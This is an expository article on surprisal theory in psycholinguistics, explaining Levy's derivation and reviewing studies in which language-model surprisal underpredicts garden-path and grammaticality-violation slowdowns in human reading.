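# Roger Levy and the underprediction of garden-path difficulty by language model surprisal

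## Surprisal theory and van Schijndel and Linzen's challenge, 2001 to 2021

According to surprisal theory, the less probable a word is given the words before it, the harder it is to process and the longer readers spend on it. John Hale proposed the idea in 2001, and Roger Levy, then at the University of California, San Diego, gave it a more general foundation later in the decade. Levy is now a professor at MIT, where he heads the Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory. Computational psycholinguistics uses mathematical and computer models to study how people process language.

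To test the theory, researchers need the probability of each word in its context, which they get from language models that estimate what word comes next in a text. These estimates predict reading times well for ordinary prose. For garden-path sentences, they correctly predict where readers slow down but greatly underestimate how much. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is in the language models or the theory.

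### Garden-path sentences

Most readers of "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" first take "fed" as the main verb, with the girl giving food to the lamb. That reading leaves "remained" without a subject. The sentence is grammatical only if "fed the lamb" describes the girl, meaning that someone fed the lamb to her and she remained calm. Adding "who was" prevents the misreading: "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm." Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) print a slightly longer version of this pair, from recent reading experiments, in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*.

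Linguists call the first version a garden-path sentence because its opening favours one grammatical analysis, or parse, that a later disambiguating word, here "remained", rules out. The garden-path effect is the extra time readers need at that word compared with the version containing "who was".

Experimenters often measure the effect with self-paced reading. The screen shows a row of dashes in place of the sentence. Each key press uncovers the next word and turns the previous one back into dashes, and the computer records the time between presses. Readers often press the key before they have finished processing a word, so some of the delay appears on the words that follow it. Because of this spillover, psycholinguists usually compare reading times over a critical region of several words, beginning with the disambiguating one.

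The older explanation of the effect has two stages. The reader follows one or a few parses and drops the rest. When the surviving parses fail, a separate repair process, called reanalysis, has to rebuild the right one, which takes time. In *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) contrast such accounts with single-stage models, of which surprisal theory is the leading example. In a single-stage model, the reader keeps the right parse but gives it a low probability, and "remained" slows the reader for the same reason any other unexpected word does. This account is appealing because predictability affects reading everywhere, so if it also explains garden paths, there is no need to suppose a special repair mechanism for them.

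### Surprisal as a change of belief

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero, a word with probability one half has one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, derived surprisal from grammar, proposing that the load a word imposes depends on how much probability it removes from the grammatical options still open. The paper won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026.

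Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, which *Cognition* published in 2008, derived the same formula from a different idea. Levy supposed that a reader holds a probability distribution over all the complete structures the sentence might turn out to have, where a structure is the words and their grammatical analysis. Each new word makes the reader revise the distribution, and the word's difficulty is the size of the revision. Levy measured that size by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

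The proof that relative entropy equals surprisal takes only a few steps. Write P(T) for the probability of a structure T before the sentence begins. Since T already contains its own words, its probability after the reader has seen the first k of them is

Pₖ(T) = P(T) / P(w₁…wₖ)

for every structure compatible with those words. The next word eliminates some structures. For each one that survives, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is

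Pₖ₊₁(T) / Pₖ(T) = P(w₁…wₖ) / P(w₁…wₖ₊₁) = 1 / P(wₖ₊₁ | w₁…wₖ)

T has dropped out of the right-hand side, so every survivor grows by the same factor. The relative entropy is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the new distribution:

D(Pₖ₊₁ ‖ Pₖ) = Σ Pₖ₊₁(T) log [Pₖ₊₁(T) / Pₖ(T)]

The logarithm is the same for every T and the probabilities sum to one, which leaves −log P(wₖ₊₁ | w₁…wₖ), the surprisal of the new word.

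The mathematics does not establish that a larger revision of belief takes a reader more effort. A reviewer pointed out to Levy that updating a set of numbers need not take more work when the numbers change more. Levy conjectured in reply that if the brain represents probabilities as levels of activation, a large change of belief is a large physical change and plausibly takes more effort.

The proof also assumes that the reader keeps every possible parse in mind, weighted by its probability. Psycholinguists call this full parallelism. Levy accepted that real readers may not do this, but argued that the equality should still hold approximately, because a few parses hold most of the probability in typical sentences. His argument looks weakest for garden-path sentences, because understanding them depends on a low-ranked parse. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle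 Filters for Sentence Processing*, examined this issue with a particle filter, a model that keeps only a limited number of sampled parses.

### The causal bottleneck

Levy concluded from the equality that grammatical structure can make a word harder or easier only by changing the word's probability. He called surprisal a "causal bottleneck" between the structures in a reader's mind and the difficulty the reader experiences. Two models of grammar that assign the same probabilities to the words in a sentence therefore predict the same reading times, even if they give the sentence entirely different phrase structures.

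Levy gives the example of a grammar revised to distinguish animate noun phrases from inanimate ones. If both kinds follow verbs in the same proportion as they occur elsewhere, the revised grammar gives words the same probabilities as the original, so surprisal theory's predictions don't change. The distinction affects them only if it captures a regularity that the original grammar missed. Rival theories lack this property. In a theory where readers discard low-ranked parses, for instance, splitting one category into two may change which parses they discard.

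Under the bottleneck claim, only word probabilities count, so researchers can test a theory about parsing with a language model that has no explicit grammar. The claim also makes the theory easier to refute. If two words have equal surprisal but one takes longer to read because of the structure it belongs to, the claim is wrong.

A toy version of the lamb sentence, with invented numbers, shows how the theory predicts a garden-path effect. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb" the right parse has a probability of 0.05, and that "remained" has a probability of 0.2 under the right parse and 0 under the wrong one. The overall probability of "remained" is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, a surprisal of 6.6 bits. In the control, "who was" leaves only the right parse, so "remained" has a probability of 0.2, a surprisal of 2.3 bits. The difference is 4.3 bits, which is −log₂ 0.05, the surprisal of the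 right parse. The frequency of "remained" doesn't affect this difference, because it adds the same amount of surprisal in both sentences and cancels.

### From bits to milliseconds

Levy noted that his theory has a single free parameter, the amount of difficulty that one bit causes, so the theory alone does not determine whether 4.3 bits should slow a reader by five milliseconds or fifty. Until somebody measured that amount and showed that it stays constant, a garden-path experiment could test only whether the disambiguating word was read more slowly than in the control, which almost any theory would predict.

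Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, measured how reading time changes with a word's probability. They used eye movements from ten people who each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text, and self-paced reading times from 35 undergraduates who read short passages of American English. They estimated the probabilities with a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it, and then fitted curves that could have taken almost any shape. The curves were straight when plotted against the logarithm of probability, from words that were nearly certain down to words with a chance of one in a million. In self-paced reading, the slowdown appeared on the three words after the unpredictable one. Summed over those words, it was nearly the same size as in the eye-movement data.

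If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, each halving of a word's probability, or one extra bit of surprisal, adds the same number of milliseconds to its reading time, however probable the word was to begin with. Van Schijndel and Linzen put Smith and Levy's figure for self-paced reading at about 4 ms per bit. Under surprisal theory, a rate measured on plain sentences must also hold for garden-path sentences. In the toy case, it predicts an effect of 17 ms. If readers actually slow down by 60 ms, the theory has a problem that testing only the direction of the effect would not reveal.

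The linear relation between surprisal and reading time has had one serious challenge. In *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (2021), Brothers and Kuperberg reported from a large, well-controlled self-paced reading study that reading time is linear in probability itself. If so, surprisal theory could hardly explain any garden-path effect, because a drop in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 would barely change reading time. Later evidence has favored the logarithm. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024), which Levy co-authored, found support for it across diverse sets of reading data. FORRT's public record of replications lists one attempt to repeat Brothers and Kuperberg's result, an eye-movement study from 2026, and marks it as failed.

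### Van Schijndel and Linzen's first test, 2018

Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen were the first to apply the conversion to garden-path sentences using broad-coverage language models. Their two studies together examined three constructions. The table illustrates these with variants of the lamb sentence, but the experiments used other sentences of the same types. The part in brackets turns each ambiguous sentence into its control.

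| Construction | Example | Observed effect, 2018 study | Predicted effect, 2018 study | Observed effect, 2021 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/S | The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | 17 ms | 2–7 ms | 15 ms |
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | 64 ms | 4–10 ms | 28 ms |
| MV/RR | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | not tested | not tested | 22 ms |

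The labels name the competing analyses. In NP/S, "the lamb" looks like a noun phrase object of "found" but begins an embedded sentence. In NP/Z, it looks like the object of "attacked", but that verb has no object (a "zero" object). In MV/RR, the first verb looks like the main verb but belongs to a reduced relative clause.

In their 2018 conference paper, *Modeling garden path effects without explicit hierarchical syntax*, van Schijndel and Linzen used reading times from an earlier experiment by Grodner and colleagues, in which 53 college-age people read NP/S and NP/Z sentences. They computed surprisal with six language models. Three were parsers with explicit grammars learned from hand-parsed *Wall Street Journal* text. The other three were recurrent neural networks, which process text word by word, keep a running summary of it, and receive no grammatical annotation. One network learned from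 the same newspaper text, one from 2 million words of Wikipedia, and one from 90 million. To convert surprisal to reading time, van Schijndel and Linzen used a rate of 3.75 ms per bit, which they read off a graph in Smith and Levy's article.

All six models predicted a slowdown in both constructions, as surprisal theory requires. For NP/S, the observed slowdown was 17 ms, and the best prediction, 6 or 7 ms, was within the experiment's error bars. For NP/Z, the observed slowdown was 64 ms, but the highest prediction was only about 10 ms. The gap was wider in a second set of published reading times, where the observed effects were 50 and 152 ms per word and the predictions were again at most 10 ms. Van Schijndel and Linzen put less weight on this set because its participants had seen the sentences in chunks of several words, which probably encouraged them to commit to the wrong parse.

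Better language models did not clearly improve the predictions. Van Schijndel and Linzen trained three networks of different sizes on the same text. The largest was 24% better than the smallest on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts words, yet its predicted NP/S effect was, if anything, slightly further from the human one. They treated this result as provisional because they had few sentences and the effects were small.

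The borrowed conversion rate was the weak point in the design. Participants in a laboratory experiment full of awkward sentences may read more slowly than people reading newspaper prose, and each bit of surprisal may slow them more. Van Schijndel and Linzen conceded that a higher rate could correct the NP/S prediction, but it could not also correct the NP/Z prediction, because the models assigned similar surprisal to the two constructions.

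### The 2021 study

In their 2021 journal article, van Schijndel and Linzen addressed this weakness by estimating the rate from the experiment itself. The reading times came from online studies by Prasad and Linzen, in which 224 participants read the NP/S and NP/Z sentences and a separate group of 73 read the MV/RR sentences. Van Schijndel and Linzen ran a regression on the larger group's reading times for filler sentences, which were ordinary sentences without these ambiguities. It predicted the time on each word from the surprisal of that word and of the three before it, while controlling for word length, word frequency and position in the sentence, among other things. For their main network, each bit of surprisal added 1.10 ms to the next word, 0.37 ms to the one after that and 0.39 ms to the third. The total, a little under 2 ms per bit, is about half of Smith and Levy's figure. Online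 participants read much faster than people in a laboratory, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

They used two recurrent networks this time. The main one was trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's sentences are longer and more complex than those most people encounter in daily life, so a network trained on them might assign too little surprisal to garden-path constructions. The second network was therefore trained on soap opera dialogue, where the average sentence has nine words, compared with 27 in the Wikipedia text.

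The two networks made very similar predictions. Both predicted a slowdown in all three constructions, but one significantly smaller than the human effect. The shortfall was small for NP/S, moderate for MV/RR and very large for NP/Z. At 2 ms per bit, the observed 28 ms slowdown for NP/Z would require a surprisal difference of 14 bits, so the disambiguating word would have to be about 16,000 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the control. The 22 ms slowdown for the lamb construction would require 11 bits. In the toy case, the right parse would need a prior probability of about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20.

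Van Schijndel and Linzen checked whether either of two flaws in the networks might explain the underprediction. First, the networks might be unable to produce probabilities that low. But they fairly regularly gave words in the filler sentences more than 18 bits of surprisal, roughly what the NP/Z effect requires. Second, the networks might be insensitive to the ambiguity. To test this, van Schijndel and Linzen added up the probabilities that the main network gave to each part of speech at the critical point. The network favored a verb in the control sentences, but in the ambiguous ones it favored a preposition or a punctuation mark, which fit the wrong parse. It had therefore followed the wrong parse much as people do, but still underpredicted the difficulty of recovering from it.

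The networks also ranked the constructions incorrectly. Readers found NP/Z hardest and NP/S easiest, but the networks predicted slightly less difficulty for NP/Z than for NP/S, and about the same for MV/RR as for NP/S. Van Schijndel and Linzen relied heavily on this result, because no change in the conversion rate can reverse an order. The reversal is not robust, though. In the 2018 paper, most of the models, including a Wikipedia network from the same source, predicted slightly more difficulty for NP/Z than for NP/S on very similar sentences. In both studies, the models predicted similar difficulty for constructions that differ greatly for human readers, which is enough to rule out any single conversion rate.

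Two-stage accounts explain the difference by how much of the parse the reader has to rebuild. In "The girl found the lamb remained calm", the lamb stays inside the verb phrase of "found" when the reader corrects the parse. In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", the reader has to do more, taking the lamb out of one clause and making it the subject of another. Surprisal theory can't explain the difference by the amount of rebuilding. Van Schijndel and Linzen concluded that human readers probably use some mechanism besides surprisal. They might repair the failed parse, or process the words again with that parse suppressed.

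They were cautious about how much this proved, because surprisal theory concerns the probabilities in readers' heads, which the networks only approximate. A different model might fit, they wrote, if its surprisal at the disambiguating words were much higher overall and higher for NP/Z than for NP/S. Their candidates included recurrent neural network grammars, which build an explicit parse while predicting words, and transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. They had tested neither. Training the networks on text closer to what the participants had read and heard might also narrow the gap.

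Van Schijndel and Linzen also saw a danger in this freedom to choose the language model. A researcher could alter a network to detect the three constructions and divide the probabilities by whatever factor made surprisal fit the reading times perfectly, but that fit would not explain them. To avoid this circularity, they recommended choosing the language model by criteria independent of the garden-path data, such as how well it predicts ordinary text or how it handles other constructions.

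## What Wilcox, Vani and Levy found in 2021

Van Schijndel and Linzen had named two kinds of language model that might do better, recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs) and transformers. That same year, Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) tested one of each in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, which compared four language models with human readers on sixteen test suites (sets of sentences). The models again predicted the direction of most effects but greatly underestimated their size.

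Only one of the study's sixteen suites contains garden-path sentences. Nearly all the others compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, so the study is mostly about what happens when a word breaks a rule of grammar. Later work often cites it as evidence about garden paths. For example, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, list it beside van Schijndel and Linzen's article on that subject.

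### The sixteen suites

Wilcox and colleagues adapted the suites from a benchmark for language models that Levy's laboratory had helped to build a year earlier. Each suite has 20 to 25 items, and each item comes in four versions. Apart from the garden-path suite, they fall into five families:

| Rule | Suites | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clefts | 1 | What she did was see the giraffe | What she spied was see the giraffe |
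| Filler-gap dependencies | 3 | I know what my mother sent to Taylor | I know what my mother sent the present to Taylor |
| "Any" and "ever" | 4 | No senator that the journalist likes has ever won | The senator that no journalist likes has ever won |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3 | The lawyers next to the mayor are organized | The lawyers next to the mayor is organized |
| Reflexive pronouns | 4 | The queen who hunted the rabbits saw herself | The queen who hunted the rabbits saw themselves |

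In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as "what" (the filler) requires a missing phrase (the gap) later in the clause. "Ever" needs a negative word in the right position, and a "no" inside the relative clause doesn't count. Many of the items contain a misleading word like this "no". In the agreement example, the singular "mayor" comes right before a verb that must agree with the plural "lawyers".

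One of the filler-gap suites is a partial exception, because its contrast involves expectation, as a garden path does. A reader who has reached "I know who my mother" may have expected a verb after "who", but the sentence can still end grammatically.

The garden-path suite uses the same construction as the lamb sentence:

1. The artist painted a portrait was impressed with the work.
2. The artist that was painted a portrait was impressed with the work.
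3. The artist drawn a portrait was impressed with the work.
4. The artist that was drawn a portrait was impressed with the work.

All four are grammatical, and in all four somebody else made the portrait for the artist. In the first, readers tend to take "painted" as the main verb until "was impressed" rules that out. "That was" prevents this misreading in the second, and "drawn" prevents it in the third because "drawn" can't be a main verb on its own. So "was impressed" should be harder to read in the first than in the second or the third. Leaving out "that was" should also add more difficulty with "painted" than with "drawn", because only "painted" is ambiguous. (The paper prints the wrong labels beside these sentences, but the design follows this logic.) For most items, the average human times and all four models matched all three predictions.

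The versions with "drawn" are useful because leaving out "that was" makes a clause harder to read even when it isn't ambiguous. Vani, Wilcox and Levy (2021), in *I(nterpolated) Maze*, found that leaving out "who was" slowed readers at the later verb even in "The woman given the sandwich tripped", where "given" allows only one parse. The slowdown was smaller than with the ambiguous "brought", and surprisal from the transformer GPT-2 showed the same pattern. The difference between an ambiguous sentence with "who was" and the same sentence without it therefore probably includes some difficulty that the ambiguity doesn't cause.

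### The Interpolated Maze task

Van Schijndel and Linzen used self-paced reading, where a word's difficulty often shows up on later words. Wilcox and colleagues used a version of the Maze task, which *The maze task* (Forster, Guerrera and Elliot, 2009) presented as an alternative. At each step, the participant sees two words and presses a key to choose the one that continues the sentence. After "The beaver", the choice might be between "slapped" and "pretty". A wrong choice ends the trial. Researchers measure how long the participant takes to choose correctly. Participants have to fit each word into the sentence before they can choose it with confidence, so most of the delay falls on the difficult word itself.

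The Maze task was little used at first, partly because someone had to find a distractor that didn't fit the sentence for each word. In *Maze Made Easy*, Boyce, Futrell and Levy (2020) automated this search with a language model. Their program looks for a distractor with at least 21 bits of surprisal in that context and matches it to the correct word in length and frequency. They ran the task online and found it far more sensitive than self-paced reading to the difficulty of resolving an ambiguity.

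Ungrammatical sentences cause a problem for the standard version, G-Maze, in which every distractor is a real word that doesn't fit. If participants have to choose between "see" and another unsuitable word after "What she spied was", neither answer is right. A second version, L-Maze, uses non-words such as "bliffor" as distractors, so the right answer is always clear. But participants can find it from the spelling alone, without following the sentence.

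The Interpolated Maze, or I-Maze, mixes non-word and real-word distractors. Wilcox and colleagues put non-words in the critical regions and at about a quarter of the other positions, chosen at random so that non-words would not mark out the critical words. Real-word distractors everywhere else forced participants to keep following the sentence. Vani and colleagues compared the three versions and found that a mismatch in a cleft slowed participants in G-Maze and I-Maze, but they did not detect the effect in L-Maze.

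The task also locates difficulty well. In *Using the Interpolated Maze Task to Assess Incremental Processing*, another 2021 paper, the same three researchers studied relative clauses such as "the banker that the lawyer irritated", which are harder than "the banker that irritated the lawyer". Earlier eye-tracking and self-paced reading experiments had found most of the extra difficulty at the noun or verb inside the clause. In the I-Maze, the extra difficulty appeared where surprisal theory predicts it, at the "the" before "lawyer", which is the first word to show which kind of clause it is. It added about 70 ms there.

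Wilcox and colleagues recruited participants for the sixteen suites on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, and collected reaction times from thirty people for each item.

### The models and the direction of the effects

Two of the four models, GRNN and JRNN, were recurrent networks. GRNN was trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, which makes it similar to van Schijndel and Linzen's main network. JRNN is much larger and was trained on about a billion words. GPT-2, the transformer, was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The RNNG was trained on sentences annotated with their parses, with orders of magnitude less text than GPT-2. Its scores are averages over three trained copies.

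Wilcox and colleagues first looked only at the direction of the difference in difficulty. They gave a model a point whenever its surprisal in the critical region was higher in the version that should be harder. They scored the human data the same way, using each item's average reaction time. Guessing would give 50%. The paper's total is 13 of 16 suites on which humans scored above chance, but its text names four suites at or below chance, which would leave 12. Overall, the models scored about as well as the humans. Suites with high human scores also tended to have high model scores, with correlations of 0.71 for GPT-2, 0.68 for JRNN, 0.65 for the RNNG and 0.45 for GRNN. The GRNN correlation was not statistically significant.

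Most of the human failures were on reflexives. People did badly when the correct pronoun was singular, as in "The lawyer who the judges fear hurt herself", and seem to have had a general bias toward "themselves". The models shared this bias only when the correct pronoun was "herself", where it was much stronger than in people. With "any" and "ever", the models did much worse than people at telling a "no" in the right place from a "no" in the wrong place. Despite these differences, the overall scores were similar, so on this measure the models do not appear much less sensitive to grammar than people.

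### The size of the effects

The second analysis compared the size of the human slowdowns with the size predicted from each model's surprisal. Wilcox and colleagues used van Schijndel and Linzen's method, which multiplies a difference in surprisal by a conversion rate. They estimated a rate for each model by regression on all the trials with non-word distractors, controlling for word length and frequency. The shortfall in the table is the average difference between the human slowdown and the predicted one. The last column counts the suites where the prediction fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the human slowdown.

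| Model | Conversion rate | Mean shortfall | Suites outside the human interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.0 ms per bit | 95 ms | 7 of 16 |
| RNNG | 19.0 ms per bit | 107 ms | 8 of 16 |
| GRNN | 8.8 ms per bit | 117 ms | 9 of 16 |
| JRNN | 0.5 ms per bit | 126 ms | 12 of 16 |

The last column makes the models look better than they were. Humans showed a positive slowdown in only 11 of the 16 suites, and where the human effect is close to zero, a model can fall inside the interval by predicting almost no slowdown. JRNN fell inside it in four suites with a rate of half a millisecond per bit.

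That rate also shows that a low conversion rate can produce underprediction by itself. At 0.5 ms per bit, a word that is a thousand times less probable in the ungrammatical version, a difference of about 10 bits, should slow the reader by only 5 ms. JRNN would need a difference of 200 bits to predict a slowdown of 100 ms. Its shortfall is therefore almost no evidence about whether its surprisal was too low at the ungrammatical words. The regression found little relation between JRNN's surprisal and the reaction times. Any noise in a model's surprisal lowers the estimated rate and therefore the predicted slowdowns.

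JRNN predicted almost no slowdown, so its shortfall of 126 ms must be close to the average human effect, if the reported figures are simple averages. On that assumption, GPT-2, with a shortfall of 95 ms, predicted about a quarter of the effect. The RNNG predicted less than GPT-2 despite having a higher rate, so its surprisal differences must have been smaller.

Non-word distractors may also lower the rates, since participants can reject "bliffor" without thinking about the context. Boyce and Levy (2020), in *A-maze of Natural Stories*, used real-word distractors with ordinary stories and found 23.7 ms per bit for GRNN, compared with 8.8 in this study. The lower rate is probably fairer here, because the human slowdowns also came from trials with non-words. Even the higher rate would less than triple GRNN's predictions, which were less than a tenth of the human effect by the same rough estimate.

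In the third analysis, Wilcox and colleagues refitted the regressions using only words outside the critical regions, then used them to predict the times inside those regions. The average absolute error was 163 ms in grammatical conditions and 244 ms in ungrammatical ones, among which they counted the ambiguous garden-path sentences. In the critical regions, people were mostly slower than predicted. The errors were largest for clefts, filler-gap dependencies and garden paths, and smaller for agreement, reflexives and "any" and "ever", where decoys are known to interfere with human processing.

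This analysis shows that the underprediction is concentrated where sentences become ungrammatical, but it does not fully rule out the conversion rate from surprisal to reading time as a cause. If the fitted rate is too low, predictions will be too low for every high-surprisal word, and ungrammatical words tend to have high surprisal.

### Possible confounds

Wilcox and colleagues considered two objections to their method. One was that reaction time might stop rising linearly at very high surprisal, in which case a rate estimated from ordinary words would not apply to violations. They replied that in Boyce and Levy's Maze data the relation stayed linear even beyond 20 bits. Some evidence from self-paced reading suggests that the line flattens at high surprisal, but that would make the models predict too much slowdown, and they predicted too little. The line would have to get steeper to explain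 the shortfall, and Boyce and Levy found no sign of that, though their stories contained neither deliberate violations nor non-word distractors.

The other objection was that critical regions always had non-word distractors, and switching to these from real-word distractors might itself slow people down. But outside those regions, participants were slightly faster with non-words than with real words. Any slowdown from switching should also cancel when two versions of an item are compared, since both have non-words in the critical region.

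A third possibility is hesitation. Participants in the relative-clause experiments were told to choose grammatical continuations over ungrammatical ones and real words over non-words. If participants here also looked for a grammatical continuation, an ungrammatical word would look like a mistake even though it was the right answer, and some of them may have paused to check. That would add time only to the ungrammatical version, so it would not cancel out when the two versions are compared. This is less of a worry for garden paths, because van Schijndel and Linzen found underprediction in self-paced reading, where participants don't choose between words. But their experiments had no ungrammatical sentences, so their results don't reduce the worry for the other suites.

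### What ungrammatical sentences add

Besides using a different task from van Schijndel and Linzen, Wilcox and colleagues covered many more grammatical phenomena, tested more varied models, and took their conversion rates from non-word trials instead of filler sentences. They also added the analysis of prediction errors. The biggest difference is their use of ungrammatical sentences, because these bear on reanalysis, the kind of explanation that van Schijndel and Linzen favored.

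"What she spied was see the giraffe" has no correct parse for readers to find. If people still read it much more slowly than surprisal predicts, successful reanalysis cannot fully explain the gap.

This doesn't rule out repair altogether. Readers may search for another parse and fail, or they may decide that the writer made a mistake and read "spied" as "did". Either would add reading time beyond what surprisal predicts, but the process responsible would have to be more general than rebuilding a parse.

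Alternatively, the models may give ungrammatical words too much probability. Wilcox and colleagues describe the results this way, saying that the models are less sensitive to violations than people are. This fault could explain why the models underpredict difficulty for both violations and garden paths.

The right probability for an ungrammatical word is hard to determine, though. In Levy's original derivation, a word's probability comes from the structures that allow it. If the grammar allows no structure in which "see" follows "What she spied was", its probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. Real readers do not stop forever at a grammatical error, so they must give errors some probability. How much they slow down should depend on that probability, which the basic theory doesn't specify. Language models always give a finite surprisal, but it reflects the errors in their training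 text and the way they spread probability over unlikely words, and neither need match what a reader expects. The ungrammatical suites are therefore a good test of whether language models behave like people, but a weaker test of surprisal theory than the garden-path suite.

### The verdict on single-stage models

Wilcox and colleagues agreed with van Schijndel and Linzen that the results challenge existing models, but not that the answer must lie outside surprisal. They thought single-stage models might still overcome the problem, especially models with explicit parses such as the RNNG. Their results gave this view some support, since GPT-2 and the RNNG did slightly better overall than the two recurrent networks, and the RNNG was trained on far less text than GPT-2. However, some of the comparisons involving the RNNG narrowly missed statistical significance.

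To measure how much the single-stage models underpredicted difficulty, they multiplied each model's conversion rate by increasingly large factors and counted how often the predictions fell within the human confidence intervals. According to the paper's text, 90% of predictions did so at a factor of 4 for GPT-2, 11 for the RNNG and 23 for GRNN. The figure caption gives a factor of about 10 for both the RNNG and GRNN, so the GRNN factor is especially uncertain. The text gives no factor for JRNN. Wilcox and colleagues described the gap as slightly under an order of magnitude.

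Raising the conversion rate is not a realistic way to close the gap. Multiplying GPT-2's rate by 4 would raise it to 48 ms per bit, and multiplying the RNNG's by 11 would raise it to 209. Boyce and Levy estimated rates of about 12 to 24 ms per bit for ordinary stories, depending on the model. At 209 ms per bit, an ordinary word with 5 more bits of surprisal than its neighbor would take about a second longer.

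The extra slowdown would have to come from surprisal at the critical words alone, which would require a very large change in probability. Suppose a word is one-eighth as probable in the ungrammatical version as in the grammatical one, a difference of 3 bits. Multiplying that difference by 4 gives 12 bits, which would make the word 1/4,096 as probable in the ungrammatical version. Multiplying it by 11 gives 33 bits, or a ratio of about 1 to 8.6 billion.

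A single factor could work here because the standard was much looser than the one behind van Schijndel and Linzen's argument that no single rate fits their three constructions. A prediction only had to fall inside a human interval, and with 20 to 25 items per suite the intervals were often wide.

Wilcox and colleagues suggested two ways to raise surprisal where it was too low, both of which limit the number of parses a model keeps. A model with a narrower beam keeps only a few of the most probable parses after each word, while one with a particle filter samples parses at random. If the right parse of a garden-path sentence drops out, the disambiguating word becomes far less probable. The same might happen at an ungrammatical word if much of its probability comes from unlikely parses. Timkey and colleagues later found that narrowing the beam enlarged the predicted garden-path effects but left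 them far too small. Maina-Kilaas and Levy proved that particle filters amplify the predicted effects.

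## Are the language models or the theory at fault? Tests from 2022 to 2026

Surprisal may underpredict garden-path difficulty because the language models' probabilities differ from readers' expectations, or because readers also do something else that takes time, such as reanalysis, which surprisal theory leaves out. Both could be true. Wilcox's seminar slides, *Going Beyond “Humanlike”*, present this choice as a dilemma. They also add Llama, a newer language model, to the 2021 Maze comparison, and it underpredicts the slowdowns too.

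Measuring readers' own probabilities would settle whether the models or the theory is at fault, but the usual method, the cloze task, can't measure very low probabilities. In this task, people continue a sentence fragment and researchers count how many choose each word. Researchers would need tens of thousands of answers to reliably observe a word with a probability of one in 10,000. They have therefore altered the language models or looked more closely at what readers do.

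### Giving grammar more weight

Grammar may matter more to readers than to language models, because a reader has to work out what a sentence means while a model only has to predict the next word. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this idea with four recurrent networks, which they trained to predict both the next word and its supertag, a label for how the word combines with its neighbors. This let them measure syntactic surprisal separately. It is high when a word forces an unlikely structure and low when a noun is expected, even if the noun that appears is rare. They then estimated separate conversion rates for ordinary and syntactic surprisal from filler sentences.

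Adding syntactic surprisal raised the predicted garden-path effects at the disambiguating word by only about 2 to 4 ms, and they remained about an order of magnitude too small.

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, depart further from surprisal, although Hale is the John Hale who proposed it in 2001. They build on a way of splitting surprisal into two parts:

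surprisal of a word = change in beliefs about structure + average surprisal of the word once those beliefs have changed

In the toy version of the lamb sentence, "remained" has 6.6 bits of surprisal. Switching to the right parse accounts for 4.3 of them, and seeing "remained" rather than some other word accounts for the other 2.3. Surprisal theory predicts the same slowdown for every bit, whatever its source. Zhou and colleagues propose that garden-path difficulty comes from the change in structure alone. They trained a parser to assign probabilities to whole sentence structures before it saw the later words, and measured how far each new word shifted those probabilities. This measure fitted garden-path reading times better than surprisal did.

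If Zhou and colleagues are right, Levy's causal bottleneck fails, because structure affects difficulty directly and not only through the word's probability. But their account is more flexible than surprisal theory. Under relative entropy, the measure in Levy's proof, the structural change can never exceed surprisal. They used a wider family of measures, with an adjustable parameter that changes how heavily large shifts count.

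### The size of the gap

The 2021 studies had too few participants to measure the effects precisely. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) reported self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. It used the three constructions that van Schijndel and Linzen had studied, but with the same disambiguating word and the same two words after it in all three. "Remained relatively calm", for example, appeared in an NP/S, an NP/Z and an MV/RR sentence.

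On the word after the disambiguating one, readers slowed down by 202 ms for MV/RR (the "fed the lamb" type), 150 ms for NP/Z and 64 ms for NP/S. GPT-2 predicted about 7 ms for MV/RR, and its predictions for the three constructions were too close to tell apart. The human effects were much larger than in van Schijndel and Linzen's data, where MV/RR slowed readers by 22 ms. Huang and colleagues suggest the effects were larger because each participant read only four sentences of each kind, too few to get used to them.

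Timkey and colleagues, in their paper on limiting the number of parses, give a simplified version of the calculation for MV/RR. Over the disambiguating word and the two that follow, readers took more than 300 ms longer in the ambiguous sentence. GPT-2's surprisal there was about 4 bits higher, and the filler sentences gave a conversion rate of about 2 ms per bit. The predicted effect is therefore

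4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

At the same rate, an effect of 300 ms would require a difference of 150 bits, which means these words would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the ambiguous version. It is hard to see how any experience of language could give a reader such an expectation. Raising the rate to 75 ms per bit instead would again make the predictions for ordinary words far too high.

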